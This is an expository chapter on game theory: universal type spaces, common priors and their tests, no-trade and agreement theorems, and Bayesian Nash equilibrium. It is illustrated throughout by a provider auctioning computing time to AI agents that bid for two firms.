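
### How large the universal type space is

Another level of belief adds nothing to the type space T, because a belief about the state and the other agent's type is already a type in T. Beliefs about T therefore don't require another space. T is large because it keeps all the information in the infinite hierarchies.

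Suppose the provider rounds every probability to the nearest tenth. There are then 11 possible first-order beliefs about the cluster. A second-order belief assigns probabilities to the 22 combinations of a state and a first-order belief, and there are 44,352,165 ways to do this. The number of third-order beliefs has 73 digits. Without rounding, even a second-order belief is a distribution over a continuum. *Data as Commodity* (2025), which applies Harsanyi's framework to the pricing of information, calls the universal space the correct general answer but "useless for computation".

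The set of types T can be as large as Δ(S × T), the set of beliefs about states and types. A set always has more subsets than members, but a belief need not assign a probability to every subset. It assigns probabilities only to events that follow from finite-order statements by countably many logical steps, and countably many of these probabilities determine the rest. With two states, T and Δ(S × T) each have as many members as the number line.

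Meier (2002), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, showed that this restriction is needed. He studied agents whose beliefs are only finitely additive, which is all that Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice imply. No universal type space exists if every subset must have a probability and there are at least two agents and two states. A universal space does exist if probabilities are required only for suitable collections of subsets. However, a hierarchy of finitely additive beliefs that is coherent at every finite level can still extend to the whole in more than one way, so the finite levels do not determine what the agent believes.

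### What the different versions assume

A map from one type space to another preserves beliefs if it keeps the states of nature fixed and sends each type to a type with the same beliefs about the state and the other agents' corresponding types. A type space is universal if every type space with the same states and agents has exactly one belief-preserving map into it. Any two universal spaces therefore map into each other, and they can differ only in how their types are labelled.

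Mertens and Zamir proved that a universal space exists if the set of states is compact. Brandenburger and Dekel needed only a complete separable metric space, which covers the number line and most other sets that appear in applications. In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, Heifetz and Samet (1998) dropped every assumption about closeness and convergence. They assumed only a measurable space, which is a set together with a list of the events that have probabilities.

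| Version | What the set of states must be | Example | Is every coherent hierarchy a type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and Zamir | compact | a value between 0 and 10 | yes |
| Brandenburger and Dekel | a complete separable metric space | a value with no upper limit | yes |
| Heifetz and Samet | any measurable space | any set with a list of events | not always |

Heifetz and Samet start from type spaces rather than from all the coherent hierarchies, because joining the levels of a hierarchy into one belief can fail without a suitable notion of closeness. They write down statements such as "the cluster stays up" and "agent 1 gives this a probability of at least 0.7", combine them with "not" and "and", and allow statements about the probability that an agent gives to any earlier statement. For each type in every possible type space, they collect the statements that are true of it. The universal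 space consists of all these collections. Each collection comes from a type that already has a countably additive belief, so they can carry that belief over instead of constructing one from the levels.

The choice between the versions makes no difference for the computing slot, because any finite set of states is compact. It starts to matter if the provider lets values be arbitrary numbers.

### Coherent hierarchies that no type has

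The "not always" in the last row of the table comes from an example in Heifetz and Samet's 1999 paper. The example uses a sequence of subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, of a kind that Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen had used in 1948. Each of the sets A₀, A₁, A₂, … contains the next, and no number belongs to all of them. Yet no set with a length below 1 can cover any of them.

Suppose a number is picked at random and written down n times, with the first copy required to belong to A₀, the second to A₁, and so on. Because of how the sets are spread out, this defines a probability distribution for every n, and each distribution agrees with the one before. But an infinite sequence of copies is impossible, because the number would have to belong to all the sets, and no number does. A probability measure for the whole sequence would have to give probability one to the event that all the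 entries are equal. No sequence satisfies that condition, so no such measure exists.

Heifetz and Samet turn this into a problem about beliefs. They let each state of nature be an infinite list with one entry from each of the sets. They take a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … to mean that the true state is s₀, agent 1 is certain that it is s₁, agent 1 is certain that agent 2 is certain that it is s₂, and so on. A probability distribution over such sequences is therefore a belief of agent 2 about the state and agent 1's hierarchy. With suitable distributions, every level of agent 2's beliefs agrees with the level below, so agent 2's hierarchy is coherent. But no type in any type space has this hierarchy, because no countably additive belief agrees with all the levels at once.

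By contrast, Pintér (2012) claims to prove in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* that, for any measurable space of states, the universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy. He argues that the 1999 example is not a counterexample because its hierarchy is outside the space of hierarchies he considers.

Pintér's argument does not seem to succeed. Pintér tests a simplified version of the example in which the states of nature are the numbers from 0 to 1. That interval is compact, so Mertens and Zamir's theorem guarantees that the failure cannot occur there. In the original example, the states are lists with entries from all the sets A₀, A₁, A₂, …, and the gaps in these sets cause the failure. Pintér also objects that Heifetz and Samet rearrange the factors of a product of sets, but relabelling the factors consistently does not change which events have probabilities. His theorem is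 supposed to hold for every measurable space, including the one in the example, so the two results cannot both be right. The 1999 example is more trustworthy because it is explicit and its steps can be checked one by one.

Similar trouble arises when the uncertainty is about what the other player will do. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, uses types that hold beliefs about the other player's strategy and type. In finite games, a strategy is consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality exactly when it survives repeated elimination of strategies that are never a best response. Zoble shows that this equivalence can hold for every game with infinitely many strategies and bounded payoffs only if every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. The standard axioms of set theory include the axiom of choice, which implies that some sets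 have no well-defined length, so the equivalence fails for some of these games. Without the axiom of choice, the remaining axioms do not settle the question. A provider that accepts bids in whole cents up to some maximum avoids both problems.

### Small type spaces inside the universal one

The provider's table has two types for each agent, and the universal space has infinitely many. The map that preserves beliefs sends each type in the table to its hierarchy, so each agent's two types become two members of the universal space. A high agent 1 still gives probability 0.8 to the hierarchy of a high agent 2 and 0.2 to that of a low one.

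These four hierarchies form a belief-closed subset. Each agent's types in the subset are certain that the other agent's type is in it too, so calculations that start there never lead outside. Heifetz and Samet conclude that a modeller can use whatever type space is convenient, even a finite one, because the analysis carries over to the universal space. (If two types have the same hierarchy, the map merges them, and this can matter because such types may still play differently.)

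Adding a type can change the hierarchies of the existing types as well as enlarge the subset. In the table where agent 1 sometimes has to rerun a failed job, both types of agent 2 have new first-order beliefs. A high agent 1 still thinks that agent 2 is high with probability 0.8, but its second-order belief has changed because agent 2's first-order beliefs have changed. The same is true of a low agent 1. The new subset therefore contains none of the four original hierarchies, although the provider added only one row.

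If the provider adds the rerun but forgets to update agent 2's beliefs, it gets another belief-closed subset, which contains the original four hierarchies and a fifth. The fifth belongs to an agent 1 that has a rerun and is certain that agent 2 has never thought of the possibility. Such an agent could exist, so the model correctly describes a different situation, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

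Mertens and Zamir also proved that finite type spaces can come as close as one likes to any hierarchy in the universal space. To see how, suppose the provider wants to match the first three orders of some hierarchy about the cluster:

1. Give each agent one type at level 0. It thinks the cluster is equally likely to stay up or fail, and is certain that the other agent is at level 0.
2. Add eleven types for each agent at level 1, which put the probability of staying up at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. All are certain that the other agent is at level 0.
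3. At level 2, add types with different beliefs about the state and the other agent's level-1 types, again rounded to a grid.
4. At level 3, do the same with beliefs about the state and the other agent's level-2 types.

The list is finite and belief-closed. If the grids are fine enough, some level-3 type will match the first three orders as closely as the provider wishes. From the fourth order on, its beliefs depend on the arbitrary choice at level 0 and may be far from the target. Close beliefs do not guarantee similar behaviour, since even a small difference at a distant order can produce a large difference in behaviour. No single joint table could yield the beliefs of all these types, because a level-3 type is certain that it faces a level-2 type, but every level-2 type is certain that it does not face a level-3 type.

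### Adding the abilities and aims of AI agents

An AI agent may be unsure what another agent can do and what it wants, as well as which state of nature is true. Bergemann and colleagues include this in the construction by adding abilities and payoffs at every level. Let 𝒜 be the collection of all the sets of actions that an agent might be able to carry out, and U₂ the set of payoffs that agent 2 might have. For two agents, the sets of agent 1's possible beliefs are

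H₁ᵏ⁺¹ = Δ(S × 𝒜 × U₂ × H₂ᵏ),

and the same formula holds for agent 2 with the subscripts exchanged. The recursion starts from a set H⁰ with a single member, which carries no information. At the first order, agent 1 therefore has a belief about the state, agent 2's abilities and agent 2's payoffs. At the second order it also has a belief about agent 2's first-order belief, which includes what agent 2 thinks agent 1 can do.

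Suppose an agent has at most two actions, running a job straight through or pausing it. It may be able to do either or both, so there are three possible sets of actions. A payoff is a list of eight numbers, one for each combination of the two agents' actions and the two states. These numbers have no upper or lower limit, so the set of payoffs is not compact. Bergemann and colleagues therefore follow Brandenburger and Dekel's version of the theorem, which does not require compactness.

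Since a type also includes the agent's own actions and payoffs, two agents with the same beliefs but different abilities have different types. The hierarchy again determines a single belief about the state and the other agents' types, which now include their abilities. For example, a type can describe an agent 1 that can pause a job, believes agent 2 cannot, and thinks agent 2 has probably guessed that agent 1 can. This last belief would matter if the provider asked each agent about the other.

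Bergemann and colleagues use the universal space as a benchmark. Their examples with several agents depend little on higher-order beliefs, and the general result on having agents report on one another assumes that the designer considers only finitely many types possible. They also want mechanisms that require little strategic reasoning from the agents. They think the best way to say what makes a mechanism simple or robust is to compare it with a model with nothing left out.

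With thousands of agents, specifying a separate belief about every other agent's type becomes unwieldy. In *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025), each state of the world includes a distribution of beliefs across the whole population, and each agent holds beliefs about that distribution. If the states of nature form a compact metric space, a type space containing all the coherent hierarchies still exists and is also compact. A provider with many similar bidders could then describe an agent by its beliefs about the distribution of beliefs among bidders, without specifying a separate belief about each rival.

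### Whether the agents must know the type space

People have long suspected that types only move the problem somewhere else. To predict what agent 2 will do, agent 1 has to know which belief goes with each of agent 2's types, agent 2 has to know that agent 1 knows this, and so on. The type space itself would have to be common knowledge, and if it is not, the regress seems to start again.

Brandenburger and Dekel discussed in their 1993 paper whether agents can be uncertain about which beliefs go with which types. In the universal space, a type is just a hierarchy of beliefs, so anyone who can identify the type can derive its beliefs mathematically. Any doubt about which beliefs go with a type is therefore a doubt about which type an agent faces. Suppose agent 1 doesn't know whether a high agent 2 gives probability 0.8 or 0.6 to agent 1 being high. These are two different types of agent 2,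 both already in the space, and agent 1's uncertainty is an ordinary belief about which of them it faces.

The reply still requires all the agents to have the same list of states and the same list of participants in mind. If S leaves out the possibility that the cluster fails, no agent in the universal space over S has thought about it. The agents must also be coherent and commonly certain that they are, which is a substantive assumption about software.

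More importantly for the provider, the reply does not cover small type spaces. By using the two-type table, the provider assumes that each agent is certain the other's value is 10 or 4, certain that the other is certain of the same thing about it, and so on at every order. The provider makes the same assumption about the figures of 0.8 and 0.2. Any belief-closed subset smaller than the universal space requires assumptions of this kind. The theorem shows that they are consistent, but the provider needs evidence about the two firms and their agents to know whether they are true.

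### Agents that stop reasoning at some depth

Every type in the universal space has beliefs of every order, as does every type in the provider's short table, but an agent with a finite depth of reasoning does not. Suppose agent 1 has estimated how likely the cluster is to fail and what agent 2 thinks that likelihood is, but has never considered what agent 2 thinks agent 1's estimate is. Agent 1's hierarchy stops at the second order. No type in an ordinary type space fits this agent, because a belief about agent 2's type includes a belief about everything agent 2 believes.

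The level-0 types in the finite approximation do not solve the problem of representing an agent whose beliefs stop at the second order. A type built on them still has definite beliefs at the fourth order and beyond, which the provider chose arbitrarily.

Willemien Kets extended Harsanyi's framework to such agents by limiting the events that an agent can reason about. An agent of depth two can give a probability to "agent 2 thinks the cluster will probably fail", but not to "agent 2 thinks that agent 1 thinks so". *All Types Naive and Canny* (Heifetz and Kets, 2012) then constructed a type space that contains all types of finite and infinite depth. The types of infinite depth include those of agents that reason without limit but consider it possible that others do not. A provider is likely to need these types when a strong model bids against a weak one and has some idea of the difference.

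Leaving finite-depth reasoning out of a model can change its predictions about behaviour. Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that, in games with a sufficiently rich range of possible payoffs, a typical type has only one action it could reasonably choose. Their result assumes that the players reason to infinite depth and that this is common belief. *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2013) shows that the result does not hold when players may reason to only a finite depth. A designer who relied on it to predict a single outcome would therefore need to know how deeply the agents reason, which is an open question for current AI agents.

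Ordinary hierarchies also omit what an agent would believe after a surprise. Suppose the provider replaces the sealed bids with an auction in several rounds, and agent 2 opens with a bid of 12 when agent 1 was certain that the hour was worth at most 10 to agent 2. Agent 1 can't use conditional probability to update its beliefs, because that would require dividing by zero. *Complete Conditional Type Structures* (2023) handles such cases with hierarchies of conditional beliefs, in which an agent has a belief for each of a range of possible observations. Coherence again requires that the lower orders follow from the higher ones, and the coherent hierarchies again form a type space. The sealed-bid auction for the computing slot doesn't need this extension, since neither agent observes anything about the other before it bids.

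## Choosing a prior and checking that beliefs are consistent

The provider's joint table is a common prior because the beliefs of all four types follow from it. A type space does not need a common prior. The provider could write down any four beliefs, and each type would still have a complete belief hierarchy and a best bid against any given rival strategy.

Samet (1996) noted in *Common Priors and Markov Chains* that the vast majority of economic applications of type spaces assume a common prior. Mechanism design also assumes one. In Novikov's Bayesian formulation of the mechanism design problem, truthful reporting has to be best on average under a prior distribution of types.

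Harsanyi called a game consistent if it has a common prior. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he advised modellers to use a consistent game unless they had special reasons not to, though he also extended his theory to inconsistent ones. Aumann summarises the argument for consistency in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). People who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, so any difference in their probabilities must come from a difference in information. On this view, a provider whose agents disagree should look for information that one has and another lacks, and add it to the types.

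### A test for two agents with two types each

The test uses odds. A high agent 1 thinks agent 2 is high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2, so its odds that agent 2 is high are 0.8/0.2, or 4. For a low agent 1, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Agent 1's odds are therefore 16 times as large when it is high as when it is low. The same calculation for agent 2 also gives 16, so the ratios match and the table passes.

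To see why the two numbers must agree, write the prior with letters:

| | Agent 2 is high | Agent 2 is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is high** | a | b |
| **Agent 1 is low** | c | d |

Agent 1's odds are a/b when it is high and c/d when it is low, and dividing the first by the second gives ad/bc. Agent 2's odds are a/c when it is high and b/d when it is low, which gives the same ratio. Any common prior without zeros therefore passes the test.

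The provider can also rebuild the prior from the beliefs by going round the table, starting with a weight of 1 for the top left cell. A high agent 1 thinks the top right cell is a quarter as likely as the top left, so it gets 1/4. A low agent 2 thinks the bottom right cell is four times as likely as the top right, so it gets 1. A low agent 1 thinks the bottom left cell is a quarter as likely as the bottom right, so it gets 1/4. A high agent 2 thinks the top left cell is four times as likely as the bottom left, which gives 1 and matches the starting weight. Dividing the weights by their total of 2.5 gives 0.4 for the top left and bottom right cells and 0.1 for the other two. No other prior fits, since each step fixes the next weight. Harsanyi proved that the prior is unique for consistent games in general.

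Now suppose agent 2 assigns probability 1/2 to each of agent 1's types, whatever its own type is. Agent 2's odds are always 1, so its ratio is 1, while agent 1's is 16. Going round the table again gives weights of 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/16, and the last step gives the top left cell a weight of 1/16 instead of the 1 it started with, so no common prior exists.

Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, give the general form of this test for beliefs without zeros. With more agents or more types, there are many routes from one combination of types to another, and a common prior exists only if all of them lead to the same weight. If there are infinitely many combinations, the weights must also have a finite total. Samet's 1996 paper gives another test. One agent forms its expectation of some quantity, another forms its expectation of that expectation, and the process continues with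 every agent taking a turn again and again. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, the limit does not depend on the order of the agents. This is why the averages in the previous table approached 0.5. With the fair-coin beliefs, the probability that the two types match stays at 0.8 if agent 1 goes first and at 0.5 if agent 2 does.

### The bet that both agents accept

Agents with inconsistent beliefs can bet against each other, and each will expect to gain. Suppose agent 2 pays agent 1 one unit if their types match, and agent 1 pays agent 2 two units if they don't. Agent 1 thinks a match has probability 0.8 whatever its own type, so it expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Agent 2 thinks a match has probability 0.5, so it expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. It is common knowledge that both expect to gain, because this is true for every type of each agent.

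No such bet is possible with a common prior. Each agent's ex ante expectation is an average over its types, so if every type expects a gain, both ex ante expectations are positive. But the payments always cancel, so under a common prior the two expectations must add to zero.

Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, gives a short proof of the converse, that a bet of this kind always exists when there is no common prior. The priors that fit one agent's beliefs, ignoring the other agent, are the mixtures of that agent's types. Every mixture of agent 1's types assigns probability 0.8 to a match, and every mixture of agent 2's types assigns it 0.5, so the two sets do not overlap. A theorem of geometry guarantees that a flat boundary separates two such sets, and this boundary gives the terms of the bet. Here the bet breaks even at a match probability of 2/3, which lies between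 0.5 and 0.8. Samet extends the argument to any number of agents and credits the result for finite type spaces to Stephen Morris.

Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, studied when agents with different priors will trade. His version of the result is stricter because it requires a common prior that gives every type a positive probability. Such a prior exists exactly when, in every bet where some type expects to gain, another type expects to lose.

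The stricter version detects the mistake of adding the rerun without updating agent 2's beliefs. That model has a common prior, which is the old table with zeros in the new row. But agent 2 is certain that agent 1 never has a rerun, so it would be willing to promise agent 1 one unit in that case. Agent 1 expects to gain from the promise if it has a rerun and to break even otherwise.

Bets like these are a problem for anyone designing rules to maximize revenue. With the fair-coin beliefs, the provider could arrange the bet on matching types and charge each agent a fee of 0.3, and both would still expect to gain. It could raise the fees in proportion to the stakes, so in the model only the firms' budgets limit its revenue, and the best mechanism has little to do with selling computing time. A common prior removes this possibility, which is a practical reason to assume one. It also protects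 the principals, because at least one of the firms would lose money on such a bet. If the jobs actually match on 80 per cent of nights, agent 2's firm loses 0.4 a night on average, before the fee.

### Why agents with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

Aumann proved the best-known consequence of a common prior in 1976. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, however different their information. The proof again averages each agent's probabilities over its types. Suppose agent 1 gives a match a probability of 0.8 whatever its type, and agent 2 always gives it 0.5. Any prior that fits agent 1's beliefs must then give a match 0.8, and any that fits agent 2's must give it 0.5, so the two agents cannot have a common prior.

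To guarantee that two people agree, their probabilities must be common knowledge, and it isn't enough that each knows the other's. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. Person 1 learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and person 2 learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. In state 1, person 1 gives probability 1/2 to the event that the state is 1 or 4, person 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. The probabilities can still differ because person 2 thinks the state may be 3, in which case person 1 would not know whether person 2's probability was 1/3 or 1.

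Agents may refuse to bet when they disagree because one has information the other lacks. Suppose the two firms' jobs are related in 90 per cent of seasons and unrelated in the rest. A match occurs on 80 per cent of nights in a related season and 50 per cent in an unrelated one. Both agents know these odds, but only agent 2 knows which kind of season it is. Agent 1 puts the probability of a match at 0.77, so the earlier bet looks worth 0.31 to it. But agent 2 will accept the bet only in an unrelated season. If agent 2 accepts, agent 1 can infer that the probability of a match is 0.5 and that it should expect to lose 0.5, so it refuses. Economists call results of this kind no-trade theorems.

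### How rare consistent beliefs are

The provider must choose four numbers, one belief for each of the four types. A joint table has only three free numbers, because its cells must add to one. Consistent beliefs therefore form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of possible beliefs, and even a slight change to one belief usually makes them inconsistent. With ten agents of two types each, the beliefs have 10,220 free numbers and the prior has 1,023. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proves that consistent beliefs have measure zero, so beliefs drawn at random would almost certainly be inconsistent. He also shows that the ratio of the dimension of consistent beliefs to the dimension of all possible beliefs falls to zero as the number of players grows.

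Hellman and Samet find an exception when some combinations of types are impossible. If firm 2 is busy only when firm 1 is, a low agent 1 never meets a high agent 2. That cell of the table is then empty, and the other three cells don't form a closed loop, so any beliefs about them are consistent.

We can infer little from these results about how often real agents share a prior, because nobody draws beliefs at random. Sharing a prior depends on whether the agents' beliefs have a common source. Similarly, clocks set by one radio signal agree, even though clocks set at random would almost never show exactly the same time.

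### Whether rational agents must share a prior

In 1987, Aumann used a common prior to argue that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view of the world. Faruk Gul replied in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) that the model can be read in two ways and that neither supports this claim. If types merely represent belief hierarchies, there was never a stage before the agents had their information, so it is meaningless to ask what they believed then. If we take the prior stage literally, the theory is no longer Bayesian in the usual sense, and Gul finds both the common prior and the agents' beliefs about their own actions problematic.

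The theorem about bets answers part of this objection. It describes a common prior using only the agents' current beliefs, so a provider can ask whether one exists without imagining an earlier stage. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) addresses the same difficulty and characterises local versions of the assumption for cases with no ex ante stage. These results explain what the assumption means, but they give no reason to believe it.

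This reply needs qualifying when there are infinitely many states. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) show that the absence of bets in Morris's sense still defines a kind of consistency in that case, but it need not correspond to any distribution. They describe two type spaces with exactly the same common priors, only one of which allows such a bet. They therefore prefer the term "consistent beliefs". For the provider's finite table, beliefs are consistent in this sense exactly when a common prior exists.

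The argument for the common prior assumption is that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asks why economists accept this about probabilities but let each person have their own utilities. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice derives both from a person's preferences and doesn't require either to be the same for everyone. Morris also thought that public disagreement was perhaps the most compelling evidence against common priors. Aumann had conceded in 1976 that people who respect each other's opinions "disagree heartily" about probabilities, but he did not find this conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning from the evidence.

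Hanson (2006) shows that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. To keep a different prior, an agent has to believe that the process that produced its own was specially related to the truth, and that differences among other agents' priors are unrelated to how likely events are. How a prior was produced is hard to check for people but easier for software, since developers have records of how they made it.

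Savage's axioms do not imply a common prior, so Morris is right that assuming one needs a separate defence. Hanson's argument can provide that defence, but only for agents that have similar origins and know that they do.

### Copies, rival models and private data

How far AI agents share priors has to be measured, since reasoning from how developers build them yields only conjecture. Two copies of one model are probably the best candidates for a common prior. Before the firms give them instructions, the copies are the same program and answer the same question with the same probabilities, apart from random variation. Hellman and Pintér note that bets made at the ex ante stage give the prior a clear meaning when that stage actually occurs, as it does here. A developer could offer a model those bets before telling it anything about either firm.

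Even copies might fail to behave as if they had a common prior. Each would have to update by conditional probability, but a language model may respond to an instruction for reasons unrelated to the instruction's value as evidence. Each would also have to know that its rival was a copy before it could assume that the rival would draw the same conclusions from the same public facts. Hédoin uses this kind of symmetric reasoning, among players in general, as the basis for an alternative account of the common prior assumption. A shared prior can also be wrong, and then the copies will agree with each other and make the same mistakes.

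The case for a common prior is weaker for models from different developers. They may have learned from much of the same public text, which would make their beliefs more similar, but their developers then trained them differently. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found that models differed in their sensitivity to framing. That finding concerned preferences, so it only weakly suggests that different models might also form different beliefs from the same description. Hanson's argument implies that two such agents could justify keeping different priors only if each thought its own training was more reliable than the other's.

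People with different private data can still share a common prior. Aumann imagines two people who both start out believing that every bias of a coin is equally likely. One sees three heads in four tosses and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3, while the other sees one head in four and puts it at 1/3. If they could see each other's tosses, both would say 1/2. If they exchange only their probabilities, neither can tell how many tosses the other's probability is based on, since one toss that landed heads would also give 2/3. They may have to revise and exchange their probabilities several times, but Aumann's theorem implies that they will continue until they agree.

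For AI agents, the difficult assumption is that they share a view of what data the other might have. Aumann's two people hold the same prior about how many tosses each is allowed, but an agent with access to one firm's confidential records may have no idea what records its rival has. Two agents could easily guess differently, even if they were copies. The four-type table cannot represent this uncertainty.

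### Estimating the prior

The obvious first step is for the provider to count past nights, and it should use the jobs that the firms actually ran, because the agents' reports may have been false. If both firms were high on 40 nights out of a hundred, both were low on 40, and they differed on 20, split evenly, the estimated prior matches the table in the running example. This estimate is less precise than it looks, because the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 43 for the odds ratio of 16.

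Frequencies also do not determine what the agents believe, and the agents base their bids on those beliefs. Because the agents are software, the provider may be able to question a copy of each one outside the auction, where the copy has less to gain from answering strategically. The provider can ask the copy how likely the rival's job is to be urgent, first with an urgent job in the copy's instructions and then with a routine one, and apply the ratio test to the answers. Exact equality is too much to expect, since if an agent rounds its answers to the nearest 0.05, stated beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 fit any ratio from about 12 to 22.

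The provider can also ask the copy before giving it any job. If the copy then thinks its own firm is equally likely to be high or low, its probability that the rival is high should be 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. If it answers 0.7, its later beliefs do not follow from its earlier ones by conditioning.

No finite list of questions to one agent can rule out a common prior altogether. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman, 1995) shows that if agents' priors differ but give positive probability to the same states, a model with a common prior can match their beliefs up to any finite order. The ratio of 16 against 1 rules out a common prior only because the provider assumes its four types are the only ones.

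### Working with different priors

If the beliefs fail the test by a wide margin, the provider can follow Harsanyi's advice and look for missing information, as in the example with two kinds of season. If it finds none, it can keep the four separate beliefs. Under the rule that charges for the answer "urgent" only if the agent wins, the fair-coin belief lowers the highest price at which a high agent 2 answers truthfully from 8.33 to 6.67. If the provider trusted the table and charged both agents 8, agent 2 would answer "routine" on urgent nights.

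Without a common prior, the two agents disagree about how often each outcome will occur, so there is no single ex ante average by which to judge the result. The provider can use the agents' beliefs to predict what they will do, and its own estimate of these frequencies to judge how well the mechanism works.

*Almost Common Priors* (Hellman, 2013) shows that if two agents' priors are close, by a measure Hellman defines, then probabilities that are common knowledge between them must be close too. He uses this result to dispute an argument economists sometimes make for common priors, that a model without them can explain any behaviour. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also derives results for agents whose priors differ. The worry that such models can explain anything is justified when a modeller chooses the beliefs after seeing the behaviour, but much less so when the provider has measured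 them beforehand.

A provider that cannot measure beliefs can evaluate a mechanism without averaging over them. In the Russian tradition that Novikov compares with mechanism design, the designer specifies only a set of possible types and judges a mechanism by its worst result over that set. Some rules, such as the fixed fee for answering "urgent", also need no prior to get truthful reports.

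## Solving the Bayesian game

A type space with a prior describes what each agent believes about its rival's type. To predict bids, the provider also needs to know what each agent expects its rival to do. Solving the game means finding a plan for each agent that sets a bid for each of its types, so that every type's bid is a best reply to the other agent's plan.

### Bayesian Nash equilibrium

In the table where the two firms' jobs match on 80 per cent of nights, a high agent whose rival bids 6 if high and 3 if low does better to bid 7, as we saw. If both high agents bid 7, each wins with probability 0.6 and expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, while a bid of 8 would win for certain and gain 2. If both bid 8, each expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A bid of 9 would then gain only 1, and a bid of 4 would beat only a low rival, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so a high agent has no reason to move from 8. A low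 agent that bids 3 expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, and any other bid gives it nothing or a loss.

The plan "8 if high, 3 if low", followed by both agents, is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In general, strategies s₁ and s₂ form such an equilibrium if, for every type t₁ of agent 1 and every bid b,

Σ p₁(θ, t₂ | t₁) × u₁(θ, s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂)) ≥ Σ p₁(θ, t₂ | t₁) × u₁(θ, b, s₂(t₂)),

and the same holds for agent 2. The left side is what type t₁ expects from its planned bid, and the right side is what it expects from b. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, also define an approximate version, the Bayesian ε-equilibrium, in which no type can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its action.

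This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the four-player game described earlier, in which each type is a separate player and its payoff is its interim expected payoff. The inequality means that no type can gain by changing only its own bid. Each type uses its own beliefs, so the definition does not require a common prior.

If a common prior gives every type a positive probability, the same plans are also a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the two agents choose whole plans before they learn their types. An agent's ex ante payoff is a weighted sum of its types' expected payoffs, and each type's bid affects only its own term. A plan therefore maximizes the ex ante payoff exactly when every type's bid maximizes that type's expected payoff. A type with probability zero drops out of the sum, so the ex ante condition does not restrict its bid.

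The slot auction has a second equilibrium, in which high agents still bid 8 but low agents bid 4. A low agent then gains nothing, but it would also gain nothing from a lower bid. The provider earns 6 a night on average in the first equilibrium and 6.4 in the second. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the agents will play.

### A first-price auction with many possible values

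Two possible values per firm are too few to model most auctions. Suppose instead that each firm's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and that the agents may bid any amount. The highest bidder still wins and pays its own bid.

Suppose agent 2 bids half its value. Agent 1 wins with a bid of b if v₂/2 is less than b, which means that v₂ is less than 2b. For bids up to 1/2, this has probability 2b. If agent 1's value is v, it expects

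(v − b) × 2b.

A higher bid wins more often but gains less from each win. The derivative of the expected payoff with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2, and the second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. Bidding above 1/2 doesn't help, because a bid of 1/2 already wins for certain. Bidding v/2 is therefore a best reply for every v. By symmetry the same is true for agent 2, so bidding half the value is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. For example, an agent with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 0.32. Bidding 0.3 or 0.5 would give it 0.30.

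The calculation checks a guess, but we can also derive the rule. Let β(v) be an increasing bidding rule that both agents use. An agent with value v that bids as if its value were z wins with probability z, and expects z × (v − β(z)). In equilibrium z = v must be the best choice, so the derivative with respect to z must be zero there:

v − β(v) − vβ′(v) = 0.

The last two terms sum to minus the derivative of vβ(v). So vβ(v) has derivative v and equals v²/2, which gives β(v) = v/2. With n agents, the same steps give a bid of (n − 1)/n of the value, so ten agents would each bid 90 per cent of what the hour is worth to them.

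In this auction an agent does not need to predict its rival's bids very accurately. If agent 2 bid its full value, a bid of b would win with probability b, and agent 1's expected payoff, (v − b) × b, would also be highest at b = v/2. Accurate prediction matters more in the slot auction with two types, where a high agent's best bid rises from 7 to 8 if its high rival bids 7 instead of 6.

### When an equilibrium exists

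Every Bayesian game with finitely many players, types, actions and states has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Nash proved this for all finite games, and the game played by the types is finite. The slot auction is finite if the provider sets a highest permitted bid.

Games with infinitely many types or actions need further conditions to guarantee an equilibrium. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that equilibria exist for a broad class of such games, with separate theorems for players that randomise and players that do not. They describe a player's behaviour by a joint distribution over its types and actions. *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* later improved the existence result and stated it using the more familiar behavioural strategy, which gives each type its own distribution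 over actions. Such theorems usually require payoffs to vary continuously with actions. They also usually require the joint distribution of types to give probability zero to any event that would have probability zero if the types were independent.

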